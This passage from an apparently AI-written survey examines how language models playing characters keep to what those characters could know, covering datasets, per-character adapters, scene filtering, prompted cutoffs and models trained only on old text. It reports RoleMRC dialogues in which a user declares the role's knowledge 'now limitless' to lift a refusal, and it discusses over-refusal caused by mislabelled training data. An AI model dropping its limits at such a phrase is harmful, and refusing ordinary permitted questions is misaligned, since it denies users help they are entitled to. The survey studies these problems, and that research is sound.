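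*RoleMRC* offers a fairer comparison because its models have a role description when they reply. The dataset has 10,200 invented roles, such as a local business owner. In the test, the model reads some passages and a question, and has to answer if the subject is within the role's knowledge and refuse if it isn't. A judge model scores style and boundary-keeping separately:

| Model | Right style | Boundary kept |
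|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard chat version | 84.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 97.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard chat version | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 96.5% | 72.8% |

Both models reached nearly perfect style but still misjudged the boundary about a quarter of the time. But the training favored style. In RoleMRC's own DPO pairs, the worse reply is a plain version of the better one. If the right response is a refusal, both replies refuse, and only the better one uses the role's voice. These pairs teach the model to refuse in character, but not when to refuse. Pairs that contrast a refusal with a leak, or an answer with a needless refusal, might have improved boundary-keeping more.

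Another, simpler reason why style comes first is that training data contains many more examples of it. Nearly every line a character speaks demonstrates its voice, but only some questions test the limits of its knowledge.

The Kuaishou team saw a similar split between style and lore. They trained an untouched copy of the original model by having a fine-tuned model, the teacher, score each word of the copy's replies. The copy scored 90.1 for consistency in playing characters from the team's fictional world, close to the teacher's 90.6, but only 9.5 for knowledge of that world, compared with the teacher's 34.3. The researchers explain that the copy almost never produced the world's names and facts, so the teacher's scores could not reinforce them. A second stage, which trained the copy directly on the teacher's word probabilities for questions about the world, raised the knowledge score to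 32.9.

That experiment measured the model's knowledge, not what its characters withheld. The two are connected, because a model with no information about a town can't infer which characters have been there.

### Wrong examples in the training data

Each training question needs a label for whether the character could answer it. With thousands of characters, a language model usually assigns these labels, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may get the character wrong.

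Lu and colleagues had people check 400 of Ditto's questions, half meant to suit the character and half to be beyond the character's knowledge. Larger models wrote suitable questions much more often than smaller ones, but the researchers still found noticeable errors in the data from the largest. For example, a model given Winston Churchill and Albert Einstein might write a question about the bombing of London as one that only Churchill could answer. Einstein lived until 1955 and would have known about the bombing, so it would be wrong for him to refuse the question.

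RoleRef's labels appear to be cleaner. Liu and colleagues checked 100 items by hand and found that 93 had replies that suited the role's knowledge. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 14%.

RoleMRC's labels have a more basic problem, which is that a question's distance from a role's profile doesn't show whether the character could answer it. For each role, the researchers searched 808,700 reading exercises and labeled the question closest in subject to the profile as within the role's knowledge and the furthest as beyond it. For Jessica Thompson, a business owner, the furthest question was how to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. Many business owners can do that, and she is also given passages on the subject. For Evan Brightcode, a web developer, it was which foods raise the number of platelets in the blood. It is more plausible that he wouldn't know this,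 but his profile doesn't mention medicine, and the only limit it gives is that he doesn't know much about servers and databases.

Such errors do more damage than random ones. If 7% of labels were wrong at random, most examples of any kind of question would still be labelled correctly, and a large dataset would largely average out the mistakes. RoleMRC's errors all teach the model that people know nothing outside their jobs, which leads to over-refusal. They also affect the test, since a model that lets Jessica convert a temperature loses a point for a sensible reply. Part of the gap between 75% and a perfect score may therefore come from wrong labels.

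The cross-supervision experiment suggests that cleaner data alone would not solve the problem for small models. Replacing the 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor with the 72-billion one gave the smallest student better questions and replies to train on, but the student's knowledge score rose only slightly. Lu and colleagues report a similar pattern for rejection and conclude that the training data isn't the main bottleneck. But their students still lacked the profiles, so even perfect labels would have left them guessing about characters they knew little about.

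### Knowledge that another character needs

Fine-tuning can teach a model to withhold a fact without removing it from the model's weights. RoleMRC's models kept most of their general knowledge after training that included thousands of refusals. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, Qwen's score fell from 71.8% to 71.2% and Llama's from 63.3% to 60.0%. The models therefore probably still know how to convert the temperatures they refuse to convert when playing Jessica.

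In a model for a single character, a developer might want to delete knowledge the character shouldn't have. In a shared model, deleting the fact of who killed Harry's parents would keep Gandalf from revealing it, but Hermione needs to know it. The model therefore has to keep the knowledge and decide each time whether the current character may use it. Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning barely changes what a model treats as true is encouraging for shared models, because they need to retain this knowledge.

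The drawback is that one sentence from a user can switch off a refusal. RoleMRC even trains models to allow this. In some of its dialogues, the role refuses a question, the user announces that the role's knowledge is now limitless, and the role answers. In others, the passages don't contain the answer, so the role should keep refusing. After training, the models responded correctly in 87% to 92% of such conversations. The answer is often in the passages, so these scores don't prove that the models recalled anything from their weights.

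Training can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with any character. Fine-tuning on role-play cut the Kuaishou model's overall score for using software tools from 24.8 to 12.5. Its score on one test of making several tool calls at once fell from 93.0 to 0.5. The final model scored 24.8 overall again, but the team had made it by teaching role-play to the original model, which had never lost the ability. We therefore can't tell from its score whether fine-tuning had erased the ability or only hidden it.

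### Characters the model has never read about

A model can infer a good deal about what Newton didn't know because its training data covers his life and times. It has no such data about a character that a user has just invented, so it has to rely on the profile. Unlike most profiles, RoleMRC's include a section on the limits of the role's knowledge, but that section may name only one or two subjects, as Evan's does.

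This should make boundaries harder to keep for invented characters, although the evidence is indirect. In *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 109 famous characters from films, dramas and animations with 102 characters from stories that a model had written for the study. All the profiles have the same 38 fields and are about 700 words long, so the main difference is whether the character was already in the tested model's training data.

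In single-question interviews, all five models tested did slightly better with famous characters than with invented ones. Qwen3 235B had the largest gap, averaging 4.63 out of 5 for famous characters and 4.45 for invented ones. In scenes with three characters and 18 turns, 15 of 20 comparisons showed no significant difference, and invented characters did better in the other five. With GPT-oss 20B, for example, invented characters averaged 23.5 out of 100 and famous ones 14.0. As scenes lengthened from 6 to 24 turns, famous characters did worse relative to invented ones.

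Jun and colleagues suggest that as a conversation continues, it gradually replaces what the model learned in training as the main influence on its replies. Their measurements of attention, which show how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, only partly support this. As scenes grew longer, Qwen3 8B attended relatively less to the earlier dialogue and more to the reply it was writing. The researchers interpret this as a shift toward knowledge from training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such knowledge matters less as the conversation continues. They measured attention in only this one model.

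None of their scores directly measures whether a character stays within its knowledge boundary. They measure qualities such as consistency, manner of speaking and story quality, and a character can do well on all of these while knowing too much. A character's fame can also make the boundary both easier and harder to keep. Knowing Harry Potter's life helps a model work out what he has not yet experienced in his first year, but it also lets the model reveal his future. A newly invented character has no published future, so the model can leak only general knowledge or something in its input.

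Researchers could test this directly with the study's material, because each invented character shares a story with two others. They could ask all three about the same events and check what each one claims to know. They could then do the same with three famous characters from one film.

### A separate model or adapter for each character

Developers can avoid much of the problem by using a separate model for each character. If a model plays only Gandalf, a rule based only on the question can be right every time about what he knows. Shao and colleagues chose separate models for this reason but give no figures for the benefit.

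Separate models are expensive. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Neeko*, looked for a cheaper arrangement based on LoRA, whose small set of added weights is called an adapter. For an input x, a layer with original weights W₀ then computes

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx,

where B and A are the small trained matrices, r is their inner dimension and α is a constant. Neeko divides B and A into blocks, one for each character. Training on Caesar's dialogues changes only Caesar's block, so it can't disturb Newton's.

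When a user asks for a character, Neeko compares the request with stored descriptions of all the characters and switches on the block for the best match. The user doesn't have to name the character. For example, a request for the evil wizard in *Harry Potter* who can talk to snakes should switch on Voldemort's block. Neeko chose the right block every time for characters it had trained on.

Yu and colleagues compared the costs of three designs, using Character-LLM's data and eight characters:

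| Design | Memory | Training time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each character | 107.8 GB | 48.6 hours |
| One adapter shared by all characters | 13.5 GB | 1.7 hours |
| A block for each character (Neeko) | 13.6 GB | 2.0 hours |

At this rate, separate models for Ditto's 3,902 characters would take up about 53 terabytes. Neeko's blocks have roughly 2 million weights per character, so 3,902 of them would total about 8 billion weights, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter model they attach to. That is manageable, especially since a conversation needs only one block at a time.

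The benefit for boundary-keeping is much less clear. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, scored how well each model avoided false knowledge when the character's world conflicted with the real one. Among the Llama-based systems, separate models scored 6.55, Neeko 6.44 and the shared adapter 6.35. GPT-3.5 with only a prompt scored 6.54. With the same designs built on ChatGLM, the shared adapter scored higher than Neeko, 6.76 to 6.35. In a test of whether characters stay distinct when the user switches to a different one every turn, Neeko scored 5.87 and the shared adapter 5.83. If eight characters interfere with one another in a shared adapter, these tests barely detect it.

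New characters are harder for systems with separate parts. Neeko can train a new block, which requires dialogues for that character, or blend existing blocks based on their characters' similarity to the new one. Blending needs no new data, but there is little reason to expect it to produce the right boundary. A mixture of Socrates and Newton might sound like a plausible philosopher from 1200 but contain no information about what people knew then.

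The researchers tried both methods on the one character they had held back. On the false-knowledge score, the blend got 6.27, the new block 6.44, and the shared adapter, after further training on the character, 6.42. A chat version of Llama 2 with only a prompt also got 6.44. Human raters saw larger differences, giving the new block 4.77, the shared adapter 4.46 and the prompted model 3.98. They did not rate the blend. A single test character is not enough to settle which design handles new characters best.

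Separate parts also leave two problems unsolved. First, all the characters inherit general knowledge from the original model. Shao and colleagues trained a separate model for Beethoven, but it still explained quicksort until they trained it on protective scenes. Second, a character's knowledge changes over time. Harry knows different things in his first and seventh years, so a single block for Harry still has to infer from the prompt how much of his story has happened. Using a separate block for each point in the story would mean training Harry many times.

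Small adapters may also lack the capacity to learn characters from an unfamiliar world. When the Kuaishou team tried LoRA on Qwen3 8B, the model quickly learned the dialogue format and how to follow a profile, but very little about the fictional world. Faster training taught it more of the lore but caused obvious overfitting. The team then retrained all the weights instead, which caused the damage to tool use. Neeko's tests would not have exposed this weakness, because the models had already learned about its characters, such as Caesar and Newton.

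### Larger models reject better after the same training

Ditto's results suggest that sharing a model is not the main obstacle. If it were, more characters and more stored knowledge should make boundaries harder to keep. The four sizes of Qwen rejected unsuitable questions about equally well before training, but afterward the larger ones did better. The largest model improved the most, even though it contains the most knowledge that could leak. None of the 100 test characters had appeared in training, so the models had learned something about boundaries that carried over to new characters.

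Each model in that comparison was trained on its own dialogues, and the larger ones generated better dialogues. Cross-supervision removes this advantage by training students of every size on the same data. Lu and colleagues report that larger students still did better on both knowledge and rejection. Larger models probably contain more information about each character, which helps them identify what the character wouldn't know.

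Using a larger model helps less reliably without training for the task. In RoleRef, where scores run from 0 to 2, the larger Llama 3.1 model scored 1.20 on events the character missed, compared with 0.88 for the smaller one. Qwen2 improved only from 0.88 to 0.98 with size, and Mistral's larger model scored 0.92, below the smaller model's 1.26.

Training can also make up for size. On RoleMRC's boundary test, the trained Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.8%, while the standard 72B version scored 65.5%. The trained Llama 8B came within two points of the standard 70B. The small models were trained on data with the same questionable labels as the test, so their scores may partly come from learning how ignorance is labeled in RoleMRC.

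The most encouraging results come from models with no special training for the characters. In Zhang's scenes, most of the proprietary models kept to the boundaries of successive new characters, although for some strong models this depended on the layout of the prompt. The scenes spell out what each character can hear and understand, so the model doesn't have to infer the limits from a name or a short profile. This suggests that one model can keep many boundaries apart when it has a clear record of each, and that much of the difficulty in Ditto and RoleMRC is working out where the boundaries are.

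## Can the knowledge be kept away from the model?

With prompting and training, the model still has the secret and must avoid revealing it. A developer can instead decide outside the model what the character has access to, and put only that into the model's input. Acting companies in Shakespeare's day similarly gave each actor only his own lines and cues. Limiting the input works very well if the secret would otherwise reach the model that way and somebody has recorded who knows it, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

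### Filtering a scene

Zhang, whose scenes hide a fact from the character but not from the model, also tested ways of filtering those scenes. In the most reliable one, called the character view, a program uses the record of who can perceive what to rewrite the scene before the model reads it. The program keeps events the character can perceive and replaces each of the others with whatever the character could still notice. A remark in a language the character doesn't know becomes a note that someone spoke in that language, and a private message becomes a note that someone sent one. The program deletes speech that is out of earshot.

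The scene with Mira Sen and the glove shows the effect. These are Qwen3.5 9B's replies when a companion asks what she has learned about the item and its location:

| | Full scene | Character view |
|---|---|---|
| Input when Mira can't hear Alex | Alex's remark, marked as inaudible to her | An empty list of observations |
| Mira's reply | "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church" | "I haven't received the latest findings yet" |
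| Input when Mira can hear Alex | Alex's remark, marked as audible to her | Alex's remark |
| Mira's reply | "Alex mentioned the glove is in the church." | The same |

Mira talks of "findings" because the general description of the scene, which stays in the input, mentions that the team hasn't shared its latest finding.

Across the 11 open-weight models, the character view cut net use, the measure of leakage that corrects for lucky guesses, from 60.7 points to zero. That was almost certain, because a model can't repeat an arbitrary hiding place it hasn't been told. It is more informative that the filter did so little harm, with characters passing on the facts they were allowed to know roughly as often as before.

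Characters given the character view also still noticed what they should. In four of the models, Zhang compared this view with deleting the hidden event. Both methods stopped the leak, but characters always mentioned the visible part of the event, such as Alex putting something away, with the character view and did so in only 32% of replies after deletion. With the full scene, they mentioned it in 73% of replies.

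### Letting the model do the filtering

The character view requires a correct record of what each character can access. Without one, a developer can ask the model to work out what the character can access. Zhang's list-first prompt has the model list only what the character can perceive and understand at that moment, and then answer from the list. This lowered leakage by 64.7% on average. Use of permitted information fell by only 2 points, measured on speech that a working translator had made accessible.

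Results varied widely between models. Four models, including Gemma 4 31B, kept the secret out of their lists of what the character perceived and then leaked almost nothing. GLM-4.7-Flash named the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists when the character couldn't understand the speech, and Qwen3.5 9B did so in 53%. Six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39% to 93% of cases. A list that includes the secret may be worse than no list, because it presents the secret as something the character perceived.

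Zhang therefore advises developers to check the list for inaccessible content. The advice is awkward because the prompt is meant for cases where no record shows what is inaccessible. A person or a second model would have to check the list, and the second model could make the same mistakes.

In another method, self-filtering, the model rewrites the scene from the character's perspective and replies from its own version. Zhang tested it on six models:

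| What the character can't access | Leakage, full scene | Leakage, self-filter | Permitted use, full scene | Permitted use, self-filter | Permitted use, character view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech out of earshot | 57 | 48 | 90% | 94% | 89% |
| Speech in an unknown language | 31 | 2 | 92% | 63% | 88% |
| A hidden action | 46 | 22 | 79% | 82% | 81% |
| A private message | 57 | 5 | 94% | 53% | 91% |

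The models let through most of the speech the character had not heard, but they removed private messages even when the character was allowed to read them. Qwen3.8 27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for characters who speak Japanese, and its use of such speech where permitted fell from 86% to zero. This resembles over-refusal, except that the model answering as the character is no longer at fault, because the information was removed before it replied.

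### Tagging the facts of a novel

Games often keep the necessary record anyway, because the software has to know who is in the room. Novels come without one. *Staying In Character*, which supplied the notation for who can know which fact, describes a system called ReverieMem that builds the record from the text:

1. A language model divides the novel into scenes and notes which of the main characters are present.
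2. For each character present, it writes a first-person summary of the scene without seeing later chapters.
3. It extracts individual facts, and attaches to each a list of the characters who can know it and the reason why.
4. It extends some facts to everyone in an organization, using a chart of who belongs to what.
5. The researchers check the facts and reasons against the scene, and correct or remove the doubtful ones.

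For eight novels, this produced 12,468 facts and covered 50 characters.

When a user asks a character a question, the system first finds the scenes from the character's own life that best match it. The model uses those scenes to write narrower questions, and the system searches for answers only among facts tagged for that character. It can repeat this for several rounds. If the scenes and facts don't support an answer, the prompt instructs the model to admit in the character's voice that it doesn't know. So when someone asks Dr. Seward whom Lucy was imitating in private, the search can't return that fact from her diary, because it isn't tagged for him.

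### KBF-QA and its results

The researchers tested ReverieMem on KBF-QA, a benchmark they built from the same novels. It has 4,386 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers and an option to refuse. The overall score, knowledge boundary fidelity, is

KBF = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/A + n₂/R),

where A is the accuracy on the n₁ questions the character can answer, and R is the share of the n₂ other questions that the model refuses. If either is zero, so is the score.

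This kind of average, a harmonic mean, lowers the score of a system that does well on one half of the test but badly on the other. Plain retrieval, for example, searches the whole book for relevant passages, whichever character is being asked. It answered 63.8% of the first kind of question correctly and refused only 10.0% of the second. Overall it was right 40% of the time, slightly more often than a better-balanced system called BookWorld, but its KBF is only 18.9.

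All the systems used the same model, GPT-5 mini:

| System | Correct answers | Correct refusals | KBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2 |
| Plain retrieval | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9 |
| BookWorld | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3 |
| ReverieMem, tags ignored | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6 |
| ReverieMem, tags shuffled at random | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6 |
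| ReverieMem, no scene summaries | 79.6% | 47.0% | 60.9 |

BookWorld, which turns novels into casts of interacting characters, was the best of the six systems the researchers compared with their own. With plain retrieval, models were much worse at keeping to what a character knows than with no retrieval. Ahn and colleagues found the same when they added passages from the novels to their prompts.

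ReverieMem's results depend on the tags that control who can see what. When the tags were ignored, its score on refusals fell by 31 points. Shuffling the tags barely affected refusals but more than halved the correct answers, because characters now lacked facts about their own lives. The model seems to refuse when it finds nothing to answer with, so the tags have to be accurate.

This is also the main weakness of the comparison, because the same kind of tag decides which questions count as beyond the character's knowledge. ReverieMem therefore had something close to an answer key that its rivals didn't have. The results are good evidence that accurate tags help, but they don't show how well a system would handle a new novel whose tags nobody had checked. The test would be fairer if BookWorld had the same tags or if independent readers labeled the questions.

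Even with this advantage, ReverieMem answered almost a fifth of the questions it should have refused. Those answers may have been guesses, or inferences from facts the character did know. They may also have come from the model's training data, which surely includes *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*.

Running the system takes fairly little computation. A reply takes 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 for a model with only a character profile, and uses a little over twice as much text. Preparing each novel takes more. Characters outside the chosen cast get no memory.

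### Other ways to divide the memory

MENTOR, a 2026 system by Zhu Zhuoning, Xingyu Gao and Hailong Shi, gives each role its own memory. As Zhang describes it, this keeps information from flowing between roles. ReverieMem stores its facts in one collection and attaches a list of names to each, which makes it easy to tell a whole club about a photograph. Separate memories seem better suited to live conversation, where a character's knowledge grows with what it hears.

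Wang, Leung and Shen (2025), in *RoleRAG*, attribute knowledge errors to confusion between people or things with ambiguous names and a lack of awareness of the character's cognitive boundary. Their system resolves ambiguous names when it builds its network of facts, then uses a "boundary-aware retriever" to select information that suits the character. They report fewer hallucinated replies from both general models and models trained for role-play.

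*DREAM* (2026) organizes a character's memory as a graph of events and their causes, and credits this with preventing leaks of future knowledge. But its main gains are 14.5% in storyline consistency and 14.9% in storyline quality, which don't measure leaks directly.

Retrieval can also fail when there is no relevant passage to retrieve. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) reports that characters asked about something outside their knowledge tend to rely on irrelevant passages or give uninformative replies. A filter can keep information the character doesn't know out of the input, but the model still has to recognize that the remaining text doesn't answer the question.

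### What a filter can't remove

Filtering the input cannot stop a model playing Shakespeare from discussing smartphones, because it learned about them in training. Zhang's filter could work perfectly because the hidden facts, such as those about Mira's glove, were made up for the experiment and so weren't in the models' training data. A model playing Harry Potter was trained on the whole series, so it can reveal his future even with no passages from the novels in its prompt.

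Filtering should therefore work best for obscure or newly invented characters. *Dynamic Context Adaptation* tested three models on 15 characters and found that none could play them effectively without outside information. Nearly everything a model can reveal about the story of a character like these comes from its input, so a developer can control it by choosing what to include. The model will still have general knowledge, such as how to write a quicksort, whatever the developer leaves out.

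### Asking for an earlier cutoff

The cheapest way to deal with knowledge in the weights is to tell the model to act as if its training had ended earlier. Researchers call this a prompted knowledge cutoff. They study it mostly because of forecasting, where a model that already knows what happened to a share price can't be tested fairly on predicting it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tried it on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, with three kinds of question:

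| What the model has to ignore | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Who is president of the United States? With a cutoff in 2022, Joe Biden. | 82.5% |
| A later meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean? With a cutoff around 2010, a ticking sound. | 70.0% |
| A later cause | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place? With a cutoff in 2018, in 2020 as planned. | 19.2% |

The figure for words is generous because it counts any reply that moved closer to the old meaning. The low figure for causes matters most for role-play. To answer the Olympics question, a model has to ignore the pandemic that delayed the games, although the question doesn't mention it. Similarly, a model playing a London banker in 1913 could warn a client against Russian railway bonds without mentioning the First World War or the Russian Revolution. Nothing in that reply would look like an anachronism,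 but the advice would depend on knowledge the banker couldn't have.

Reasoning models did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had the model write two short sentences before it answers. In one it restates its cutoff, and in the other it recalls relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their dates. They compared this with the plain instruction and with the common request to think step by step. These are the results on questions about later causes, counting only replies that were correct for the cutoff:

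| Model | Plain cutoff | Step by step | Both recall sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning makes a model recall later events, which then influence its answer. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding, because a model trained to reason may use the extra steps better than GPT-4o does when told to take them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model.

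The size of the problem depends heavily on which questions are asked. With a prompt that both studies used and a similar measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of the causal questions in the earlier study and 57% in the later one. The later study kept only questions that all its models could answer without a cutoff.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The model answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the two recall sentences. But the correct answer was always no, so a model that answered no every time would have scored 100%. The test should also include events from before the cutoff.

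A prompted cutoff takes almost no effort to set up and can differ for each character, which no other method of handling knowledge in the weights offers. Its failure rate is too high for research that depends on real ignorance, though it may be tolerable in a game.

### Unlearning

Unlearning usually means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces certain knowledge. Gao and colleagues trace it to efforts to remove particular training examples or concepts for privacy and safety. Like Asai and colleagues, they tested only prompts, so neither group's results show whether changing the weights would work better.

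A model would have to forget far more to match a character's ignorance than to lose a private address. To play Newton in 1700, it would have to lose three centuries of science and history but keep the ability to hold a conversation, which it learned mostly from modern text. It would also have to lose the consequences of the events it forgot. A model that had forgotten the pandemic might still remember that the 2020 Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021.

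A service would also need a separate edited copy of the model for each boundary. Unlearning looks more practical when many characters must lack the same small piece of knowledge, such as the ending of one novel in an app for people who are still reading it.

### Training only on old text

A model can't reveal what it never read, so several groups have trained models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) favors such models because prompting a model to act as if its knowledge ends at a certain date is unreliable.

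Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, with 7 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They tested whether these and similar models could explain historical events and say when they happened:

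| Model | Last year of text | Earlier events recalled | Later events leaked | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% to 13.5% | 0.0% to 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% to 20.3% | 0.1% to 0.6% | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% to 53.3% | 0.0% to 0.9% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2025 | not tested | not tested | 77.4% |

The lower figure in each range requires both the correct year and some real information about the event, while the higher one requires only the information. The last column gives the untuned models' accuracy on an easy set of school science questions.

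Talkie recalled up to half of the events before its cutoff and almost none after it, so poor recall in general doesn't fully explain why it missed the later events. The evidence for the weaker models is less convincing because they recalled few events from any period.

Luo and colleagues also measured how much a model is surprised by the description of an event:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes,

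where P is the probability the model gives to the text. For the historical models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterward. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has read about all these events, it stayed roughly flat.

Some later knowledge still gets into the models. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Old books may have modern introductions or wrong dates. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had dated by the first year of the series.

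Modern knowledge can also get in when the model is taught to converse, because the usual training dialogues are modern. Levine and colleagues started with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter-writing instead. They then used a current Claude model to judge Talkie's replies, which raised its score for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. This step also brought in modern habits, and a smaller version of Talkie began to answer in bulleted lists.

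Luo and colleagues were stricter. They accepted a training reply y only if

words(y) ⊆ V(p) ∪ A,

where V(p) is the set of words in a passage p from before the cutoff, and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this." TypewriterLM can therefore learn to reply without copying a modern model's vocabulary, but a judge slightly preferred the replies of GPT-1900, which had learned from a modern model's free-form answers.

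### What it costs in ability

Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did worse than the twin on average, but leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Talkie came close to the twin in basic language understanding and arithmetic.

Poor scans are probably part of the reason. In a controlled comparison, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues think they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

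Modern tests also put historical models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the style and setting of the period before 1800, TypewriterLM, a historical model, rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3 4B, a modern one, fell from 66% to 54% but stayed well ahead.

Role-play depends on writing, which is where models trained only on historical text are weakest. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored by the probability they assigned to each possible answer, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers. No model was fully persuasive. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) had already found that prompting leading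 models to write as people of the past didn't produce convincing results.

### How many characters can it play?

A date-limited model has one cutoff, so it suits characters who lived around that time. Talkie could play a banker or a farmer from 1930, but if it played Newton, its training text would still include Darwin and the telephone. Each new date requires another model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which adds models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several families of date-limited models. TiMaGPT has twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and Ranke-4B has 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Earlier dates are harder because less text survives. TypewriterLM's collection starts in 1700 and comes mostly from the nineteenth century, so a model limited to Newton's lifetime would have very little training text.

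A cutoff date also can't separate what one character knows from what another knows if they live at the same time. *Dracula* came out in 1897, so it may well be in TypewriterLM's training data, and the model could let Dr. Seward reveal what Lucy wrote in her diary. The training data contains nothing about Harry Potter, so the model could play Hermione only from a description in its input.

Such a model might be best suited to an invented story with a historical setting, such as a detective game set in 1913. The plot would exist only in the game's records, where a character view could control who knows what, and the model would know hardly anything about later years. But the suspects would converse poorly, so most game developers would probably do better to use a strong modern model with a filtered scene and accept an occasional anachronism.

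## How does this relate to a model's knowledge of its own limits?

A modern model playing Newton has to pretend it doesn't know about the Moon landings, while a model trained only on text from before 1931 has never read about them. But there are also things modern models really don't know, such as the result of a football match played after their training ended. When they speak as ordinary assistants, they should admit this instead of making something up. A model's self-knowledge is its ability to tell which questions it can itself answer correctly.

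Whether an assistant says "I don't know" should depend on what the model knows, but when the model plays Newton, it should depend on what Newton could have known. Some research on models' self-knowledge is useful for role-play, especially for scoring, but many of its methods measure only what the model itself knows.

### Calibration

Good self-knowledge requires calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Through Role-Guide and Self-Reflection*, explain that a model that says it is 90% confident should be right 90% of the time. In symbols,

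P(the answer is correct | the stated confidence is p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model answers 300 questions and states its confidence each time:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Correct answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 72 | Overconfident |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | Calibrated |
| 30% | 100 | 48 | Underconfident |

Among 100 answers given with 90% confidence, 28 would be wrong instead of the expected 10. Averages would hide the problem, because the model's average confidence and its overall accuracy are both 60%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare this to weather forecasting. At a minimum, a forecaster's average prediction should match the share of days on which it rains. A stricter test requires a match at each forecast level, so it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70%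 forecast.

A calibrated model can still have poor self-knowledge. If the model in the table had stated 60% confidence for every question, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to trust.

A model's stated confidence can also rise for no good reason. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer to an English grammar question with 90% confidence. Its confidence in that answer rose to 95% when it was told to reflect, and then to 99% when it was told that a classmate preferred a different wrong answer.

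*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, presents evidence that models can predict whether they know an answer. Kalai and colleagues cite it to support their claim that models show forms of calibration after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. This raises the question of why models so often guess instead of expressing uncertainty.

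### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that some facts follow no pattern and appear only once in the training data, such as the birthday of someone mentioned in a single obituary. A model can't work out such a fact from others and may not have learned it reliably. They estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

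Later training could teach the model to admit these gaps, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. "I don't know" therefore scores no better than a mistake, and a guess can only help. The argument first appeared in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which calls this penalty for uncertainty an "epidemic". On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declines to answer more often and makes far fewer errors.

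The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points and declining costs nothing, an answer with probability r of being right is worth

r − (1 − r)L

on average. This is positive when r is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 it needs to be more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 9, more than 90%.

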